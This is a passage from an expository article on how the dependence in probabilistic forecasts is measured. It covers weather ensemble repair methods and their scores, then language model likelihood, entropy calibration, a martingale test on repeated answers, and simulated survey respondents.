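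Lakatos measured this loss using forecasts for Germany in 2016, made 48 hours ahead with 50 scenarios each. For wind speed at 129 stations, separate calibration lowered the CRPS by 13% and the energy score by 4%. For temperature at 69 stations, it lowered them by 12% and 3%. But the variogram score became significantly worse for both variables, a loss that the other two scores did not show.

*Ensemble copula coupling* repairs the dependence by copying ranks from the original scenarios. If one original scenario has the highest temperature in Berlin and the third highest in Hamburg, the repaired scenario gets the highest calibrated value for Berlin and the third highest for Hamburg. The *Schaake shuffle* does the same with ranks from past observations. Neither method changes the set of calibrated values for any single place, so comparisons between methods that start with the same values also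 isolate dependence.

Lakatos proposed searching for better ranks, starting with ranks from past observations and trying 50,000 random swaps. The search keeps each swap that lowers a combination of the energy and variogram scores on earlier forecasts. Some versions continue to make small adjustments every day. The search improved the variogram score by up to 8% over the best existing method, a form of the Schaake shuffle, but most of the improvement over unrepaired forecasts came from the existing method. Without any repair, the variogram score was 27% higher than with the Schaake shuffle for wind and 29% higher for temperature.

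The gains were less consistent on scores that the search didn't optimize. For temperature, no version significantly improved the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which depends on the forecast's means and covariances, and the three versions without daily adjustments made it significantly worse. For wind, only some versions improved this score. No method did best on all four checks of multivariate ranks. Adding two of these checks to the search improved results on those two but could worsen results on the other two.

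In a third test, Lakatos restored the dependence in joint forecasts of wind and temperature at 24 stations. For dependence between stations, the best version improved the energy score by 4.0% and the variogram score by 3.7%. For dependence between wind and temperature, the largest improvements were only 1.2% on the energy score and 1.1% on the variogram score. Some versions did worse than the Schaake shuffle. One had a 2.2% worse variogram score between stations, and another had a 0.8% worse energy score between wind and temperature.

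Even the versions that used the same ranks every day had better energy and variogram scores, for wind and temperature separately, than existing methods that adapt to each day's forecast. Yi and Seo likewise found that swapping correlations between dates did little harm. So far, getting the average dependence right seems to matter more than adjusting it from day to day, although the available tests may be too weak to detect the benefit of adjusting it.

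### The limits of one outcome per day

Suppose the forecast errors at two stations have a correlation of 0.8 on half of all days and −0.8 on the other half, depending on the wind direction. Over a year, the errors have no overall correlation, so a forecaster who always treats them as independent would pass a check of the average correlation. A second forecaster who could tell the two kinds of day apart would have a joint log loss 0.51 nats lower. Without a second forecaster like this, testers can't tell from the first one's score how much better it could be. If they could repeat a day's weather many times, they would see that day's correlation directly.

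The number of days also overstates the amount of evidence, because weather patterns persist from day to day. Lakatos's test period is 274 days long. If the difference between two methods' scores has a correlation of 0.5 from one day to the next, and the correlation halves with each further day, those days provide about as much information on the average difference as 91 independent ones. Google DeepMind's test starts four 15-day forecasts a day, so up to 60 forecasts are scored against the weather at any one moment. Yi and Seo used only every fourth day, but their models' training periods overlap, so they decided against formal significance tests.

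Rare combinations are the hardest to check. A joint event with a 0.5% chance per day happens less than twice a year on average at a given place. Adding data from more stations helps only partly, because one heatwave can affect many of them at once. An insurer or power company may care most about these rare events.

A model can also do well on the derived quantities its developers choose to test and badly on others, as the pressure difference and the hot, dry conditions illustrate. FGN's area scores cover one variable at one time, so they don't test whether a warm Monday in one city goes with a warm Tuesday in another. Its cyclone forecasts give some evidence about movement over time. FGN located cyclones three days ahead about as accurately as GenCast did two days ahead, but this comparison measures the average track, and the result may depend little on how forecast errors are related.

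Choosing the model before seeing the test data removes part of this problem. Google DeepMind fixed FGN's design before testing it on data from 2023. Yi and Seo designed their model without using two seasons from 2026, and it beat its competitors in both. However, they ran the correlation swaps on seasons from 2023 to 2025, and they had already looked at scores from those seasons when deciding which versions of the model to consider.

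## Whole-text likelihood and repeated answers in language models

The usual score for language models already tests dependence, whereas weather models need special tests for it. A language model predicts a text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, each given the tokens before it. Developers score it by its *next-token loss*, the log loss on each token of real text. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) writes out the chain rule for this case, which shows that the next-token losses over a text add up to the joint log loss of the whole text.

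So the score reflects dependence. Suppose the main character of a story is equally likely to be named Anna or Maria. As with the trick coin, a model that keeps track of the name has a much lower loss than one that predicts 50:50 at every mention.

The sum tests joint predictions only within the stretch of text that the model processes together. Aboulalaâ describes how developers join their documents into one long stream and cut it into blocks of, say, 4,096 tokens. If two chapters of a novel fall into different blocks, treating them as unrelated does not worsen the model's score.

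Averages per token also make errors look small. An excess loss of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, so the model typically gives a real text about 22,000 times too little probability. The general bound on bad decisions, √(2d), gives no guarantee after 50 such tokens. The decisions may still be good, because the 10 nats might all come from punctuation, which hardly any decision depends on, but we can't tell from the total loss whether they do.

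### Text that the model wrote itself

Developers compute next-token loss by having the model predict each token from the real earlier tokens, not from tokens it generated. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.1% at each step to some token that never occurs there in real text, and writes nonsense from then on if it samples that token. This adds 0.001 nats per token to the loss on real text, or 1 nat per 1,000 tokens. But 63% of the 1,000-token texts that the model generates will contain such a token. The loss would be the same if the model recovered immediately, because it doesn't include any predictions made after such a token.

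Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, looked for this problem by comparing a model's loss on human text with its *entropy*, its expected loss on text it generates itself. The two are equal if the model has the right joint distribution. They tested 19 models from four families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters, by having them continue Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs.

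The loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly as the text went on, but the entropy of generated text kept rising. Larger models were only a little better. For the two newer families, the fitted trend implies that making a model ten times larger shrinks the gap by about 26% on ordinary text and 55% on programs. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

Theory doesn't rule out large gaps. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) restates a bound from 2020 on the gap over T tokens:

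√(2ε(T + 1)) × (T ln M + ln(1/ε))

Here ε is the KL divergence per token and M is the number of possible tokens. The second factor is slightly more than the loss from giving every token the same probability. With ε = 0.01, the first factor reaches 1 at about 50 tokens, so the bound is useless for text longer than a paragraph.

Instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests, lowers the model's entropy but raises its loss on human text. Cao and colleagues found that the largest tuned models had too little entropy. Lowering the sampling temperature, which favours likely tokens, has a similar trade-off.

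Matching loss and entropy is also a weak requirement. A model that predicts 50:50 for every flip of a trick coin meets it, because its loss and entropy are both 0.693 nats per flip, but the model misses all the dependence between flips.

### Answers from separate sessions

Answers from separate sessions are independent draws, so they can't reveal dependence between answers. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) point out in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* that a model's epistemic uncertainty can be identified from sequences of predictions but not from single-step predictions like these.

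Separate sessions can also give a poor picture of the marginal prediction. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it returned 42 in 78% of calls. They also had it answer opinion questions as people with given demographic traits, calling it 50 times for each combination of person and question. In 57% of the combinations, all 50 answers were the same, so identical answers are weak evidence that real people with those traits would agree.

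Asking the model for the whole distribution in one call worked better than pooling the answers of 100 simulated people. On 100 opinion questions, the total variation distance from the real survey results (0 for a perfect match, 1 for no overlap) was 0.22 with the single call and 0.46 with pooling. But asking for a distribution for each question still gives only marginal predictions.

### The martingale test

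Repeated answers can depend on each other only if the earlier answers are in the model's context. One can then test the same martingale condition as for in-context transformers. Adding an answer that the model generated may change its prediction for the next one, but these changes should average to zero.

Suppose a model first gives heads a probability of 1/2. The table shows four ways it could react to its own first flip. The last column gives the excess joint log loss on two real flips of a coin whose bias is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

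| Heads next, after heads | Heads next, after tails | Average | Martingale test | Excess loss on two real flips (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Pass | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Fail | 0.030 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Pass | 0.057 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | Pass | Infinite |

The second model's average probability of heads drifts from 0.5 to 0.6 after it conditions on a flip it generated itself. It also gives heads-then-tails a probability of 0.15 and tails-then-heads 0.25, although the order of the flips should make no difference. Falck and colleagues use a clinical trial to show why this matters. If a model fills in the results of patients who haven't been treated yet, its prediction for one patient shouldn't depend on whether it fills in that patient's result first or last.

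The test checks whether a model's predictions are coherent with one another, so a model can pass and still be wrong about the world. The third model passes without learning anything, and the fourth passes although it becomes certain after a single flip. The model that fails predicts real flips better than either of them.

The test checks coherence only in part. Suppose a model starts by giving heads a probability of 1/2, moves to 2/3 if the first flip is heads or 1/3 if it is tails, and then ignores all later flips. It passes at every step, but it gives heads-heads-tails a probability of 1/9 and tails-heads-heads 1/18, when the two should be equal if order doesn't matter. The test also makes sense only where order shouldn't matter. For example, a forecaster who expects each week of spring to be warmer than the last is right to let the predictions drift.

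### Drift in coin flips

Falck and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They had each model continue a list of outcomes. The outcomes were coin flips with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads, numbers from a normal distribution, or short texts about patients in which a symptom raised the chance of a disease from 30% to 70%.

The researchers checked whether the average outcome stayed the same throughout the continuation, and whether the covariance between two generated outcomes stayed the same regardless of how far apart they were. A model failed if its result fell outside the range expected from an exact Bayesian forecaster.

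- **Coin flips:** after 50 observed flips, most models passed over the next 25, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more frequent over the next 100.
- **Normal numbers:** in the main experiment, with 100 observed numbers and 50 generated ones, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 deviated from the Bayesian forecaster in other settings.
- **Patients:** Falck and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and both deviated.

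Falck and colleagues conclude that learning from examples in the context is not Bayesian in these models. That is right if "Bayesian" means exactly Bayesian, but the short runs of coin flips suggest that this learning can be a fair approximation of Bayesian learning. Long continuations also give a model more chances to go wrong, as with the text that turns to nonsense, so they avoided very long ones.

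The covariance check tests only whether the covariance between generated flips is constant, so a model can pass with the wrong amount of dependence. After 25 heads in 50 flips, an exact Bayesian forecaster's generated flips have a correlation of about 0.02 with one another. A model whose flips are uncorrelated also passes, because its covariance is constant at zero.

Their third check comes closer. It measures the spread in the share of heads between continuations, which should shrink as the model observes more flips. The spread shrank too slowly for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had few observations. But each continuation was half as long as the observed list, so the spread would shrink at the right rate even for a model that always predicts 1/2, and would be only about 17% too small after 50 flips. The check therefore has trouble detecting such a model, which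 the martingale test also misses.

Falck and colleagues tried no remedy, though they suggest that developers could fine-tune models to behave more like Bayesian forecasters.

### Drift in multiple-choice answers

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, moved the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions and tried remedies. They had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B write a list of 100 answers to the same question, and read the probability of each option directly from the model, which removes a lot of noise. With sampled flips alone, detecting the drift from 0.5 to 0.6 in the table would take about 160 pairs.

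The average predictions drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues found two ways to reduce the early drift. One is to collect a few *seed answers* in separate sessions and put them at the start of the context. The other is to fine-tune the model so that its early predictions match its later ones. Using both worked best.

These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge:

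| Source of the probabilities | Accuracy | Calibration error | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 78.0% | 0.107 | 3.04 |
| List of answers, no seeds | 50.0% | 0.127 | 1.52 |
| List of answers, five seeds | 78.0% | 0.197 | 0.88 |
| Fine-tuned model, five seeds | 77.0% | 0.067 | 0.79 |

Asking for a list without seeds lowered accuracy by 28 percentage points, so the request changed the model's predictions a great deal. It is therefore hard to be sure that the resulting probabilities match those the model had before the request.

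Less drift did not always mean better calibration. For OLMo-3-7B on TinyMMLU, a small set of exam questions, the calibration error rose from 0.094 without seeds to 0.151 with five seeds, and to 0.299 with five seeds and fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues accept that the martingale condition is necessary for Bayesian inference but doesn't guarantee calibration.

A bigger problem is that the prompt tells Llama to draw every answer independently and ignore its previous answers. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would never change its prediction, like the coin model that always predicts 1/2. The same behaviour would also meet the goal of fine-tuning early predictions to match later ones. The experiment shows that developers can make a model's repeated answers more stable, but stable answers may contain no information about gaps in the model's knowledge.

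### Tokens and survey answers chosen separately

Dependence between tokens can also be lost within one answer. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer "New York" or "Los Angeles". If it writes one token at a time, "York" always follows "New". A decoder (the procedure that turns probabilities into text) that picks both tokens at once from their separate probabilities would write "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. The ordinary next-token loss doesn't detect this error because it is computed from the probability of each token given the ones before it, which this decoder doesn't use. If the loss were computed from the separate probabilities instead, its average over the two tokens would be twice the minimum possible.

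Researchers have measured a similar loss in simulated surveys. They give a language model a description of a person and ask it to answer a questionnaire as that person would. If the model answers each question separately, two simulated people with the same description differ only by chance, and nothing links one person's answers to each other. Real people of the same age and occupation may love or hate their jobs, and that feeling affects many of their answers.

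Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, tested fourteen *decision models*, which return separate probabilities for every question instead of writing text, and 47 ordinary language models, which wrote all the answers in one go. A group of 263 Lithuanian employees answered a questionnaire with 68 questions about work, and the models received eleven facts about each of 100 of these employees. The score below compares the correlations between questions in the real answers with those in the simulated answers. It is itself a correlation, so 1 is a perfect match.

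| Source of the answers | Correlation score |
|---|---|
| The same 100 people | 0.92 |
| Copula fitted to other employees | 0.81 |
| Best ordinary language model (MiniMax M2.7) | 0.81 |
| Best decision model (Jev 1.13) | 0.66 |
| GPT-6 Luna, writing all answers in one text | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Luna, as a decision model | 0.34 |
| Regression on facts about the person | 0.23 |
| Independent draws from the human marginals | 0.00 |

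GPT-6 Luna matched the marginals about equally well in both versions (0.69 and 0.68 on a scale up to 1), so most of what it lost was dependence. The comparison is imperfect because the two versions had different prompts and may not use the same underlying model.

The decision models' scores in the table come from rounding each average answer to the nearest point on the scale. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė instead drew answers at random from the probabilities, the marginals of all fourteen decision models became more realistic, but their correlations became less realistic. For seven of the models, the correlation score fell by more than half. A survey researcher who looked only at the marginals would choose the random draws.

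A model that writes its answers in sequence can make later answers depend on earlier ones, but that dependence may still be wrong. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, had six models answer 100 questions from each of two American surveys, with up to three of the simulated person's earlier answers in the prompt. For each real person, they measured the distance to the most similar simulated person. They divided the 95th percentile of these distances by the 95th percentile of the distances between each real person and the most similar other real person, so a second sample of real people would score about 1.

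On the World Values Survey, where lower scores are better, the six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28, independent draws from the human marginals scored 1.16, and a copula scored 1.04. The comparison favored the last two because they used the real answers, which the models didn't have. When Kumagae and Kaneko corrected the models' marginals to match the human ones, the models' scores improved to between 1.13 and 1.15. This is slightly better than independent draws, so the models' answers contain some useful dependence, though less than a simple copula captures. Including all of a simulated person's earlier answers also helped, but no model scored as well as the copula.

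An existing correlation score did not detect any of this. The independent draws scored 0.994, while comparing two halves of the real sample gives 0.995. Kumagae and Kaneko prove that shuffling the answers to each question among people in the same demographic group doesn't change the score. It therefore measures how groups differ, but not which answers go together within a group.

Simulated people can also be too consistent. In an earlier test of 37 models on the Lithuanian data, *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) found that the answers tended to be too consistent with one another and to vary too little. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites similar work in which simulated philosophers' views were more strongly correlated than those of real philosophers.

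Models seem to produce more realistic covariances when given some of a person's real answers. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) reports that the covariances improved as the share of known answers rose. With 50% to 80% of the answers known, the completed data had the same underlying factors as the human data. Much of the completed data came from people, however, so the result is better evidence that models can fill gaps in a survey than that they can replace the people who answer it.
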